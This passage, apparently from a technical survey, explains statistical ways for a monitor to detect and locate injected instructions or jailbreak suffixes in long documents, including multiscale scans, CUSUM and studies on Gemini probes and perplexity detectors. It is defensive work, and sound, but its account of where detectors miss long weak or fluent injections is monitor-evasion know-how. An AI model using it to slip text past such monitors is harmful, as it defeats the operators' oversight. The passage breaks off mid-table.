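Searching every possible length raises the detection threshold less than the number of intervals suggests, because intervals that share most of their tokens have nearly the same score. A document of 20,000 tokens contains about 200 million intervals. If their scores were independent, the highest would be about 6.2 by chance, compared with 4.5 for 20,000 independent scores. Arias-Castro and colleagues measure the overlap with the correlation between two intervals, which is the number of tokens they share divided by the square root of the product of their lengths. They show that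 the scores of all the intervals in a document of n tokens behave roughly like n independent scores, so the threshold is lower by a factor of √2 than it would be if every interval's score were independent.

### Scanning at doubling lengths

A monitor that doesn't know L can therefore try several window lengths at modest cost. Doubling the length each time, for example, gives windows of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 tokens. Any span between about 7 and 450 tokens is then within a factor of √2 of one of these lengths. Since the signal falls by the square root of the mismatch, the worst loss is

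1 − 1/√(√2) ≈ 16%.

For example, a 57-token span could have a signal of 7.5 at δ = 1, but the best available window gives 6.4. Quadrupling the window length each time would raise the worst loss to 29%. Multiplying it by √2 instead would lower the worst loss to 8% but require about twice as many window lengths.

A step of w/4 doesn't increase the 16% loss. That loss occurs when the length mismatch is greatest, with the window 1.4 times as long as the span or the span 1.4 times as long as the window. The shorter of the two still fits inside the longer after a small shift, so the signal doesn't drop further. A shift reduces the signal only when the two lengths are similar, and then by at most an eighth. With steps of about a quarter of a window, scanning at all six lengths takes fewer than 18,000 windows in total, which is fewer than a single scan with a 40-token window and a step of one.

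Arias-Castro and colleagues use a different shortcut. They sum the scores in a fixed grid of blocks whose lengths are powers of two, adding the sums of each block's two halves to get its total. They then keep the promising blocks and try extending them with shorter blocks at either end. A 40-token span always contains a complete 16-token block, which has a signal of 4.0 when δ = 1, and the extensions recover most of the rest. This makes the search fast, but the first stage has to keep many blocks that would not justify an alarm on their own.

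When a scan uses several window lengths, a single threshold works badly. As in the earlier simulations, the many short windows produce some high scores by chance, and these raise the threshold for the long windows too.

Dümbgen and Spokoiny solve this by subtracting from each score roughly the highest value that windows of its length reach by chance. Chan and Walther adapt the method to flat intervals and rank windows by

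Z − √(2 ln(en/w)),

where e is about 2.718. In a 20,000-token document, the penalty is 4.15 for 10-token windows, 3.80 for 40-token windows and 3.20 for 320-token windows. A 10-token window scoring 4.3 is left with 0.15, while a 320-token window scoring 4.0 is left with 0.80 and ranks higher. Dümbgen and Spokoiny prove that the largest penalized score stays finite even when the scan includes arbitrarily short windows. In the large-sample limit, a test that already corrects for position needs no further correction for trying many lengths.

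The penalty greatly improves detection of long signals. In the simulations of 10,000 scores described earlier, it raised the scan's power from 39% to 89% when the raised interval covered half the sequence. When the interval covered 1% of the sequence, power was 38% without the penalty and 37% with it. Injections usually take up less than 1% of a long document, so the penalty should help little on a monitor's shortest spans. It mainly keeps the 160- and 320-token windows useful.

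More recent work extends these results. *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* (2025) gives a table of critical values for a test that covers all lengths and positions and needs only an estimate of the variance. Datta and Sen (2018), in *Optimal Inference with a Multidimensional Multiscale Statistic*, generalize the Dümbgen–Spokoiny statistic to rectangular blocks in any number of dimensions.

Chan and Walther warn that the right penalty depends on how often the scores take extreme values and is difficult to derive for a new distribution. They also describe a blocked scan, which groups intervals of similar length and gives each group its own threshold. The blocked scan suits a monitor better because the monitor can set those thresholds from data.

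The simplest version uses a Bonferroni correction, dividing the 1% false alarm rate equally among the six window lengths. The threshold for 40-token windows rises from 4.65 to 5.03, and the power of the best-placed window falls from 95% to 90%. This is a small loss given that L is unknown, and the necessary loss is smaller still, because the correction is stricter than it needs to be when windows overlap.

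This version needs at least 599 benign calibration documents per length bin, compared with 99 for a single window length, because the limit for each window length is one sixth of 1%. The monitor can avoid this larger requirement by combining the window lengths before it calibrates. It uses one set of benign documents to find the typical highest score at each window length and how much that score varies. It then standardizes the highest score at each length, takes the largest of the six results, and sets a single threshold for that number on a separate set of documents. Each document now produces one number, so the minimum is again 99 documents.

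### Gemini's probes on contexts of 900,000 tokens

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compares several ways of combining token scores on very long inputs. The Google DeepMind team trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests come from users and are not instructions hidden in documents, but detecting them similarly requires finding a short passage in a long input.

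The long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, nearly all from code in public GitHub repositories. The researchers put a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They built the benign inputs similarly, combining ordinary coding requests with repositories. They trained the probes in the table only on shorter prompts and set the thresholds on shorter validation data.

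Most of these probes add up the results of 10 or 20 separate scorers, called heads. The figures are for the probes without the optional second-stage language model.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted average of all tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
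| Highest exponential moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Highest token, 10 heads | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Highest token, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest token, trained with attention weights | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Highest token, trained with 10-token windows, 10 heads | 0.5% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Highest token, trained with 10-token windows, 20 heads | 0.4% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Highest 10-token window, 10 heads | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

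The averages failed, as expected from the dilution argument, because a 100-token request makes up only about 1/9,000 of the input. Weighting the tokens by learned attention helped only slightly.

Taking the highest single-token score avoids dilution but can produce many false alarms. The probe that uses an exponential moving average has a similar problem, because its smoothing constant of 0.5 gives an effective window of only about three tokens by the earlier formula.

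The highest 10-token window did much better than most of these, but a large part of the difference is because the thresholds were set on short prompts. As in the DeFuse test, −ln(1 − false alarm rate) estimates the average number of false alarm clumps per document. For the three probes that took the highest token and didn't train with windows, this number was between 27 and 150 times as large on long prompts as on short ones. The short attack prompts were under 10,000 tokens. If the short benign prompts were too, the long prompts were at least 90 times as long, and length alone would cause an increase of about this size. These three probes missed almost no attacks, which suggests that their thresholds could be raised without missing many more. Setting the thresholds on long benign documents would have tested these probes more fairly.

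The number of false alarms less than doubled for the highest 10-token window. The long benign prompts contain coding requests from the short test set, so those requests probably account for about 0.7 of the 1.2 percentage points, and about 900,000 tokens of code added only about half a point. That small increase is impressive, but the window may not be the reason for it. The 10-head probe that trained with the same windows and then used only the highest token flagged 1.9% of benign prompts and missed 1.7% of attacks. The miss rates fit a test set of 231 attacks, which would mean that the window probe missed seven and the highest-token probe missed four. A slightly different threshold or chance could explain that difference.

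Kramár and colleagues repeated the test but gave misses one fifth as much weight when choosing the threshold, which made most of the probes stricter. The highest-scoring 10-token window then flagged 0.4% of long benign prompts and missed 10.0% of attacks. The highest-scoring single token, from a probe trained with windows, flagged 0.5% and missed 4.8%. The two kinds of average still missed 100% and 92% of attacks. The researchers chose the window version for their further experiments, mainly because the single-token version's results varied much more from one set of training runs to another.

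The study is therefore strong evidence for taking a maximum instead of an average. It is weaker evidence for averaging over 10 tokens before taking the maximum, although training with windows does seem to help. Training on long inputs also worked. An attention-weighted average trained this way flagged 1.2% of long benign prompts and missed 1.3% of attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. The researchers report results only for 10-token windows, so the study can't show which length is best. Cunningham and colleagues varied the length in their work on Claude, and their probe did best at around 16 tokens.

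### Segment size in LongPIBench

Liu and colleagues varied the window length on documents that contain prompt injections. They cut each document into segments of a fixed number of tokens, ran an existing detector on every segment, and flagged the document if the detector flagged any of them. With longer segments, most detectors missed more attacks but flagged fewer benign documents. No detector balanced these two errors well at any segment size.

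Detectors miss more injections when segments are longer, which fits the dilution argument. Shorter segments produce more false alarms at least partly because each document contains more of them. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of benign segments and its errors are independent, it flags 33% of benign 20,000-token documents cut into 500-token segments and 87% of those cut into 100-token segments. Whole-document detectors also have trouble with fragments, which may add to the false alarms.

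The test also cuts documents at fixed points, so a cut can split an injection and weaken its signal, as with non-overlapping windows.

These results show that cutting a document into pieces doesn't fix a detector if its threshold stays the same. Each segment size had a different document-level false alarm rate, so the results don't establish that short windows are worse. To choose a window length for real traffic, the monitor's developers should first set a separate threshold for each candidate length, so that every length flags the same share of benign documents. They can then insert known injections of various lengths into other documents and compare how many each window length catches.

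## Accumulating evidence without a fixed window: CUSUM

A scan has to try several window lengths because the attacker chooses L. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, needs no window. It keeps one running total, adds each token's score x_t, subtracts a fixed allowance k, and goes back to zero whenever the total would become negative:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + x_t − k), starting from W₀ = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold h. E. S. Page published this rule in 1954 for inspecting the output of a continuous production process.

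The average benign token scores 0 and lowers the total by k, so the total keeps returning to zero. Inside an injected span, the average token raises the total by δ − k, so it tends to climb for as long as the span lasts, whether that is 20 tokens or 200. CUSUM doesn't require a choice of w, but it does require a choice of k, and the best k depends on the signal strength.

Here are the 15 scores from the scan example again, with the injection at tokens 8 to 11. The last two columns show the running total with an allowance of 0.5 and with no allowance.

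| Token | Score | Total, k = 0.5 | Total, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | −1.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 7 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **8** | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| **9** | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| **10** | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| **11** | 0.9 | **2.6** | **5.2** |
| 12 | −0.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| 13 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
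| 14 | −1.3 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.6 |

With k = 0.5, the high benign score at token 3 lifts the total to 1.6, but the next two tokens bring it back to zero. The total then climbs from zero at token 8 and peaks at token 11, so the climb covers the injection exactly. With k = 0, the total also peaks at token 11, but it has been above zero since token 3, and four tokens after the injection ends it is still 3.6.

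A peak of 2.6 is weak evidence, as the scan's 2.30 was. According to figures in *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (Noonan, 2021), benign scores alone push the total past 2.2 after an average of 50 tokens, and past 2.9 after an average of 100.

### A likelihood-ratio test that restarts

In the running example, a token's log-likelihood ratio is δx − δ²/2, or δ(x − δ/2). If k = δ/2, each CUSUM step therefore adds this ratio divided by δ. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, define the statistic as the largest log-likelihood ratio over all possible starting points. It measures the evidence that a span began at the starting point that maximizes this ratio and is still going on.

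CUSUM is closely related to the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald introduced in 1945. Wald's test adds up log-likelihood ratios one observation at a time and stops when the sum reaches an upper or a lower limit. Here, the result would be "injected" at the upper limit and "benign" at the lower limit. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for independent observations, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

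CUSUM sets the lower limit at zero and starts a new test each time the old one ends there. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) describes it as a repeated one-sided version of Wald's test. A long document needs these restarts because, without them, 10,000 benign tokens would bring the total to about −5,000 when k = 0.5, and a span that adds 20 would not bring it back above zero.

### Why the allowance matters in long text

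With k = 0, the total on benign text is a random walk that can't go below zero. It has no downward drift, so its maximum keeps rising with document length, to about 1.25√n on average. That is about 125 at 10,000 tokens, while a 40-token span with δ = 1 adds only 40.

With a positive allowance, the benign total repeatedly falls back to zero and starts a new climb. The chance that a climb reaches height h shrinks like e^(−2kh), while the number of climbs grows in proportion to n. The highest climb therefore reaches about ln(n)/(2k), the height at which n·e^(−2kh) = 1. The table includes the constants that this rough argument leaves out.

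| Benign tokens | Average highest total, k = 0 | Average highest total, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 12 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | about 39 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | about 125 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | about 395 | 10.2 |
| *Added by the injected span* | *40* | *20* |

The allowance halves what the span adds but lowers the benign maximum at 10,000 tokens by a factor of about 16. Setting k = 0 works well in a 100-token prompt, but in the 20,000-token running example it would require a threshold of almost 400 for a 1% false alarm rate. Adding 40 to the total would then raise the chance of an alarm from 1% to at most 2.3%, so CUSUM would do about as badly as the whole-document average.

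### Threshold and power in the running example

For independent normal scores, Siegmund's approximation for the average number of benign tokens before a false alarm, called the average run length, is

e^(2k(h + 1.166)) / (2k²)

when h is large. The constant 1.166 is twice the 0.583 in Siegmund's correction for the scan, and it allows for the same jumps from token to token. With k = 0.5 the formula becomes 2e^(h + 1.166). Noonan's comparison shows that it is accurate: it gives 517 tokens where the true value is 500, and 5,058 where the true value is 5,000.

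False alarms on benign text occur at a nearly constant rate. To keep the rate at 1% for a document of 20,000 tokens, the average run length has to be 20,000/0.01005, or about 1.99 million tokens. Solving for the threshold gives

h = ln(995,000) − 1.166 ≈ 12.65.

Noonan also cites a formula by Michael Hogan and Siegmund for the chance that the highest total in a fixed stretch exceeds h. This formula leads to the same threshold.

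Inside the span, the total rises by 0.5 per token on average, so it reaches 12.65 after about 25 tokens. By the end of the 40-token span it has risen by 20 on average, with a standard deviation of √40 ≈ 6.3. It is then above the threshold with probability

Φ((20 − 12.65)/6.32) ≈ 88%.

The total can also cross the threshold before the span ends, or benign tokens on either side can add enough to push it over. Counting these cases raises the power to roughly 93%. For a scan with a 40-token window, counting them raises the power from 95% to 96%.

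That scan had the advantage of being given L. When the monitor used six window lengths, the best-placed window had 90% power, hardly better than CUSUM's 88%.

CUSUM requires an assumed δ instead of a window length. For a 160-token span with δ = 0.5, a 160-token window has the same signal as before, 6.3. But a CUSUM with k = 0.5 no longer rises on average inside the span, because the average score equals the allowance. It would detect the span only a little over half the time, through chance fluctuations. Lowering k to 0.25 requires a threshold of 23.7 and raises the power to about 90%. But a 10-token span with δ = 2 then adds only 17.5 on average and usually goes undetected.

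A monitor can keep three totals with different allowances and give each a third of the 1% false alarm rate. The power in the table is the probability that the total for the whole span exceeds the threshold.

| Span | Allowance that suits it | Threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, δ = 2 | 1 | 7.0 | 83% |
| 40 tokens, δ = 1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 84% |
| 160 tokens, δ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 25.9 | 87% |

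This covers a wide range of attacks with a few operations per token and no stored scores.

These thresholds all assume independent scores. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the threshold for k = 0.5 would have to rise to about 38, nearly twice what the span adds. As with the scan, it is safer to set h from the highest totals in whole benign documents.

### The highest-scoring segment

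Each W_t is the largest sum of x − k over all runs of tokens that end at t, or zero if every such sum is negative. The highest W_t in the document is therefore the score of the best run of any length. In the worked example, that run is tokens 8 to 11. Their scores sum to 4.6, and subtracting the allowance of 0.5 for each of the four tokens leaves 2.6. In the running example, CUSUM finds the best of the 200 million possible runs in 20,000 steps.

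CUSUM is thus a scan over every length at once, with its own way of comparing lengths. A run of L tokens raises an alarm if its scores sum to at least h + kL. In the units of the scan, where we divide the sum by √L, the run has to score

h/√L + k√L.

With k = 0.5 and h = 12.65, the requirement is 5.6 for an injection of 10 tokens, 5.0 for 25, 5.2 for 40 and 7.3 for 160. It is lowest at L = h/k, or about 25 tokens. The scan with six window lengths requires about 5.0 at 40 tokens and 4.8 at 160, so it is much better than a single CUSUM at finding long, weak injections.

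Biologists search for high-scoring segments in DNA and proteins, and in 1990 Samuel Karlin and Stephen Altschul published a formula for judging whether such a segment could be due to chance. The sequence-matching program BLAST made it famous. If Y is the benign score minus the allowance, the probability that the best segment among n independent tokens scores at least S is about

1 − exp(−K·n·e^(−λS)),

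where λ is the positive number for which e^(λY) averages exactly 1, and K is a constant that also depends on the distribution of Y. The average of Y must be negative, or the best segment would simply grow with the document, and some values of Y must be positive.

For normal scores, λ equals 2k, and with k = 0.5, K is about 0.156. In 20,000 tokens, a segment score of 12.65 has a p-value of 1%, and a score of 20, the average for the injected span, has a p-value of about six in a million. A reviewer can use these p-values to rank alarms from documents of different lengths.

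The formula also works for scores whose distribution is far from normal. Suppose a detector flags 10% of benign tokens and 40% of injected ones. The log-likelihood ratio is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for a flagged token and ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ −0.41 for an unflagged one. Then λ is 1, because 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × ⅔ = 1. For an arbitrary classifier score, the monitor can find λ numerically from benign text alone.

Correlation between tokens can make these p-values badly wrong. Itkin, who applied CUSUM to hallucinations in language models' output, found λ = 0.95 from the distribution of single-token scores, but the detector's actual false alarms implied λ = 0.044. For a total of S = 20, the factor e^(−λS) is about 6 × 10⁻⁹ with the first value and 0.4 with the second.

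### Optimality for changes that last

CUSUM is famous for being optimal in a precise sense. In 1971 Gary Lorden considered all detection rules whose average run length on benign data is at least γ. He judged each rule by its worst-case average delay, taking the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable data before it. He then proved that, as γ grows, CUSUM's delay approaches the smallest possible value,

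ln(γ)/I,

where I is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes this as the first optimality result for the worst-case version of the problem. Lorden's proof uses one-sided tests, and CUSUM amounts to starting one at every observation and raising an alarm as soon as any of them succeeds. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ, and not only in the limit.

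Lorden also showed that setting the threshold for the log-likelihood ratio at ln γ guarantees the required run length. In the running example, this raises the threshold from 12.65 to 14.5 and lowers the power from 88% to about 81%.

Tze Leung Lai extended the theory in 1998 to observations that depend on each other, as words do. Tartakovsky and colleagues explain that CUSUM stays optimal to a first approximation if each ratio accounts for earlier observations and the average ratio approaches a constant after the change. The simple recursion generally fails here, so Lai limited the search for a starting point to a recent window of observations.

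These theorems assume that the change is permanent. A machine that goes out of adjustment keeps producing bad parts, so a detector will eventually notice, and what matters is how soon. An injected span ends after a few dozen tokens. If the total hasn't reached the threshold by then, it falls back to zero and the monitor misses the attack. Noonan points out that average delay means little as a criterion when the signal can disappear undetected, and recommends maximizing the probability of detection for a given false alarm rate. Speed also matters little for a document monitor because it has the whole text in advance.

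### Changes that end

*Sequential Detection of Transient Changes* (2012) treats an alarm that comes after the signal has ended as a miss. In *Detecting a Suddenly Arriving Dynamic Profile*, Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov (2017) look for the test that minimizes the worst-case probability of a miss while limiting the probability of a false alarm within a given period. This criterion is close to what a document monitor needs if the period is the length of the document.

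*Two Strategies in Transient Change Detection* (Egea-Roca, Guépié and colleagues, 2022) explains the result of optimizing a CUSUM-type test that looks back over a limited number of observations. The test has a separate threshold for every length up to the signal's duration L. Optimization makes every length except L irrelevant, which leaves a moving sum of the last L log-likelihood ratios. For a constant rise in the mean, this is the scan with w = L.

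Egea-Roca and colleagues report that the moving sum outperforms ordinary CUSUM by this criterion, but that nobody has proved it optimal among all tests except when L = 1. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) shows that a modified CUSUM is strictly optimal if the signal's length is random and each observation is equally likely to be its last, but an attacker has no reason to choose lengths that way.

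The moving sum's advantage depends on knowing L. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes that the method seems sensitive to a mismatch between the window and the signal. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) sets the window to the shortest plausible duration, because a signal shorter than the window may be much harder to detect.

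Noonan compared the power of three tests, each with an average run length of 500, on two temporary increases in the mean, one of 1 for 10 observations and one of 0.5 for 20. A moving sum whose window matched the length of the increase had the most power. A generalized moving sum, which tries every window from half to twice the true length, came second and clearly beat CUSUM. The single-window moving sum beat the generalized version only when its window was close to the true length. An average run length of 500 allows about 40 false alarms in a 20,000-token document, so the differences in power may not be the same size for a monitor with a strict limit on false alarms, but the ranking agrees with the running example.

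Another advantage of the ordinary moving sum is that the monitor can set its threshold without knowing δ. Noonan used the moving sum on pressure readings from offshore rigs, where engineers raise the pressure in a system to check for leaks. The tests vary in length and pressure, and the moving sum located all three tests in the recording.

Egea-Roca and colleagues also studied non-overlapping blocks, which are useful when scoring each block takes a lot of compute. For normally distributed scores and low false alarm rates, the best block length is about half the signal's length. A 40-token span fills at least one 20-token block wherever it falls. In the running example, the power at the worst alignment is 60% with 20-token blocks and 31% with 40-token blocks.

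### CPD Online

Alshaalan and Rodrigues's entropy detector, CPD Online, is the most direct test so far of CUSUM on the tokens of a single prompt. The attacks are jailbreak suffixes from five algorithms: 312 from AdvPrompter, 100 from BEAST and 200 each from GCG, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-HGA. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set k = 0 for their main results. For each model, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on four fifths of the 2,024 prompts and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times.

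The table gives F1 scores. For windowed perplexity, they report the best of five window lengths for each model.

| Model | Windowed perplexity | CUSUM, k = −0.5 | CUSUM, k = 0 | CUSUM, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
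| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With k = 0, CUSUM beat windowed perplexity on five models and tied on Vicuna 7B. On Llama 2 7B its AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for windowed perplexity.

CUSUM accumulates entropy, while windowed perplexity averages surprisal over a window, so they differ in both the signal and how they combine scores. To separate the two effects, the researchers tested each signal with each way of combining scores on Llama 2 7B.

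| | Surprisal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single token | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| CUSUM | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Accumulating evidence raised F1 by 14 points with surprisal and 12 with entropy. Entropy was the weaker signal in both rows, so the gain came from CUSUM. The researchers kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

The best window for surprisal, 15 tokens long, also reached only 0.74. But the windows were at most 20 tokens long and didn't overlap, so a suffix could be split between two of them. An overlapping scan with longer windows might have closed part of the gap. The experiment shows that accumulating scores works better than looking at single tokens, but it doesn't fairly compare CUSUM with a well-designed scan.

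F1 was highest at k = −0.5, a negative allowance that adds half a point at every token, and fell as k rose. This looks like the opposite of what theory recommends for long documents. These prompts are short, so a benign total has few tokens over which to drift. A negative allowance also raises the total more for longer prompts, so if the attack prompts tended to be longer than the benign ones, length may explain some of the improvement at k = −0.5. In a 10,000-token document, the same setting would raise the benign total to about 5,000.

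The suffixes also run to the end of the prompt, so within the prompt the change is permanent, which is the case Lorden's and Moustakides's theorems cover. CUSUM has only a limited number of tokens in which to detect an instruction in the middle of a report. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave injections in retrieved documents to future work.

Two further results suggest caution even for suffixes, because both detectors' false alarm rates were far above a 1% limit. On a separate set of 724 attacks and 790 benign prompts, CUSUM with its best-F1 threshold caught 84% of the attacks but flagged 29% of the benign prompts. Windowed perplexity did worse, catching 82% and flagging 37%. When the researchers picked benign prompts with higher perplexity and tuned the thresholds again, CUSUM's false alarm rate fell to 18%, while windowed perplexity flagged 99%.

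They also set the threshold without one type of attack and then tested on that type. CUSUM's advantage at k = 0 disappeared, with average F1 scores of 0.45 to 0.49 compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for windowed perplexity. These scores are low partly because each test had far fewer attacks than benign prompts, but the result still suggests that the best threshold varies between attacks. The running totals also suggest this, since they rose quickly on GCG's suffixes and more gradually on the fluent ones from AutoDAN and AdvPrompter.

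### How much a better score adds

Itkin's study of hallucinations separates the contribution of CUSUM from the contribution of the token score. Human annotators had marked at least one hallucinated passage in 943 of the 2,700 test outputs. Each detector used the same 33 features per token, and Itkin set every threshold to give one false alarm per 100 clean tokens. The delay is the number of tokens from the start of the first hallucination to the alarm, averaged over the hallucinations the detector caught.

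| Detector | Delay (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Linear score, single tokens | 30.8 |
| Nonlinear score, single tokens | 17.9 |
| Nonlinear score with CUSUM | 13.4 |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 |

Replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one saved 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM saved another 4.5. The gain from the last step, switching to a network that reads the preceding tokens, was within the margin of error. About two thirds of the improvement came from the better token score and about a quarter from CUSUM.

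CUSUM with a poor score did worse than no accumulation. When Itkin fitted normal distributions to the features and accumulated the resulting likelihood ratios, the delay was about 41 tokens. The features don't follow those distributions, so the accumulated sum was mostly noise.

The delays exclude misses, so they make the detectors look better than they are. The recurrent network with CUSUM caught only 24% of the hallucinations, while the nonlinear score on single tokens caught 40%. Hallucinated passages lasted about 11 tokens on average, and Itkin accepted an alarm at any point after the start. Many of the slower detections probably came after the passage had ended and would count as misses in the work on transient changes. One false alarm per 100 tokens is about 20,000 times the rate allowed in the running example.

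In Itkin's analysis, the delay with any score is roughly the logarithm of the average run length divided by the information the score supplies per token, so a more informative score shortens the delay. The recurrent network's score supplied 0.78 natural-log units per token, although Itkin estimated that the features contained about 3.5. Rescaling the score did not change the 0.78, and fitting a better curve from scores to probabilities raised it by only 12%.

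For normal scores the information per token is δ²/2, which is 0.5 in the running example. It grows with the square of δ, so small improvements in the score have large effects. If δ rose from 1 to 1.2 and the monitor adjusted k and h to match, the power of CUSUM on the 40-token span would rise from 88% to 98%. With δ still at 1, switching from CUSUM to a scan with its window set to the span's length would raise power only to 95%.

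## Marking where the injected span begins and ends

An alarm shows roughly where the scores are high, but a reviewer, or a program that removes the injected text, needs the positions of that text's first and last tokens. A single injection usually sets off many overlapping alarms, so the monitor first merges them into one candidate span and then adjusts the span's ends.

### From overlapping alarms to one span

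In the running example, a 40-token window shifted k tokens from the injected span scores (40 − k)/√40 on average. This exceeds the threshold of 4.65 for k up to 10, so about 21 consecutive windows raise an alarm. Together they cover about 60 tokens, 20 of them benign, so this region is a good place to search for the span but too wide to report as the span itself.

To refine the ends, the monitor fits a model in which the mean score is 0 at first, δ from token a to token b, and 0 again afterwards. Statisticians call this the epidemic change-point model, because its first applications were in epidemiology. The log-likelihood ratio of a span from a to b is

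δ · Σ (x_t − δ/2), summed from t = a to t = b,

and the monitor picks the a and b that make it largest. If δ is unknown, it can use the average score in each span instead, which again gives Z²/2. It then picks the span with the highest Z in or near the candidate region.

When δ is known, the best span is the highest-scoring segment from the previous section, using an allowance of δ/2. In the 15-score example, a threshold of 1 would raise alarms in five windows that together cover tokens 6 to 13. The likelihood ratio is largest for tokens 8 to 11, which is the true span. With an allowance of 0.5, adding token 12 would lower the sum by 1.3, and dropping token 11 would lower it by 0.4.

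This method can join two injections into one. Each injected token raises the running total by δ/2 on average, and each benign token between the injections lowers it by δ/2. If the two injections are equally long and the gap is shorter than either one, the best segment therefore tends to include both. The monitor can check for this by looking for a deep dip in the running total. With δ = 1, ten benign tokens lower the total by 5 on average, while a dip that deep occurs by chance in only about 4% of 40-token injections.

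### Measuring how well a marked span fits

Three numbers describe the match between a marked span and the true one:

- Precision is the share of marked tokens that are injected.
- Recall is the share of injected tokens that the monitor marked.
- Overlap, or intersection over union, is the number of tokens in both spans divided by the number in either.

If the injected span is 40 tokens long and the monitor marks 40 tokens but starts and ends six tokens too early, the two spans share 34 tokens. Precision and recall are both 85%, and overlap is 74% (34 shared tokens out of the 46 in either span). Reporting all 60 tokens covered by the alarms would raise recall to 100% but lower precision and overlap to 67%.

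Token-level recall differs from a detector's recall, which counts whole documents. A monitor that removes text needs high token-level recall, since any part of an instruction it leaves behind may still work. When a human reviews the marked span, a few extra benign tokens do little harm.

### Why the error depends on 1/δ²

Suppose the estimated start is m tokens too early. The span then includes m benign tokens, which lower the log-likelihood ratio by mδ²/2 on average. Chance moves it up or down by about δ√m. The wrong start can therefore look better than the right one as long as δ√m is at least about mδ²/2, or

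m ≤ 4/δ².

The same calculation applies to an estimated start that is too late and to the end of the span. Treating the sum as a continuous random walk gives an average error of 3/δ² tokens at each end. This is three tokens in the running example, where the estimated start is exactly right a little over a quarter of the time.

Document length doesn't appear in this formula, so once the monitor has found the right region, it can mark the ends as precisely in a million-token document as in a thousand-token one. Extra benign text far from the injection makes false alarms more likely, but it doesn't change the comparison between two nearby starting points.

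The average error at each end is 3/(δ²L) of the span's length, where δ²L is the square of the signal in a perfectly placed window. The 40-token span with δ = 1 and the 160-token span with δ = 0.5 both have a signal of 6.3, so the error is about 7.5% of the length, or 3 and 12 tokens respectively. An injection strong enough to detect reliably is therefore usually strong enough to locate fairly well.

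No other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization* (2020) proves that no estimator can locate a change in the mean with an error of smaller order than 1/δ², and that the probability of a larger error falls no faster than exponentially. *A review on minimax rates in change point detection and localisation* (2020) gives the same limit as σ²/δ², where σ² is the noise variance. For sequences with several changes, *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection* (2018) proves an upper bound on the error of σ² log(n)/δ², but the logarithm may not be necessary. Even if it is, going from 20,000 to 1,000,000 tokens raises the bound by only 40%.

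Correlation between neighbouring tokens' scores makes the boundaries less precise. At a correlation of 0.5, long sums have about three times the variance, so the average error in the running example rises to roughly nine tokens. A classifier that scores 15-word passages also makes the ends less precise, because passages that are only partly injected can score high.

The monitor can allow for these errors by widening the marked span. With independent scores and δ = 1, adding ten tokens at each end would cover the whole injection well over 90% of the time.

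### Taking the start from CUSUM's last reset

CUSUM needs no separate search for the start. If it raises an alarm at token τ, the estimated start is the token after the last one where the total was zero:

start = 1 + max{t < τ : W_t = 0}.

With k = 0.5 and a threshold of 2 in the 15-score example, the alarm comes at token 10. The total was last zero at token 7, so the estimated start is token 8, which is correct. With k = 0, the total was last zero at token 2, so the estimated start is token 3, five tokens too early. This error can grow to thousands of tokens in a long document.

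To find the end of the injected span, a document monitor can continue past the alarm until the total returns to zero, then mark the token where the total peaked as the end. Alshaalan and Rodrigues estimate only the start, because the suffixes in their tests run to the end of the prompt.

They also tested where the alarms of CPD Online and windowed perplexity fell on Llama 2 7B. They set each threshold to maximize F1 and sorted the prompts that raised an alarm into groups. The first three columns of figures below come from their results, and the last is calculated from them.

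| Detector | Benign prompts | Attacks with an alarm before or across the suffix's start | Attacks with alarms only inside the suffix | Share of flagged attacks with alarms only inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPD Online | 20.5% | 0% | 79.6% | 100% |
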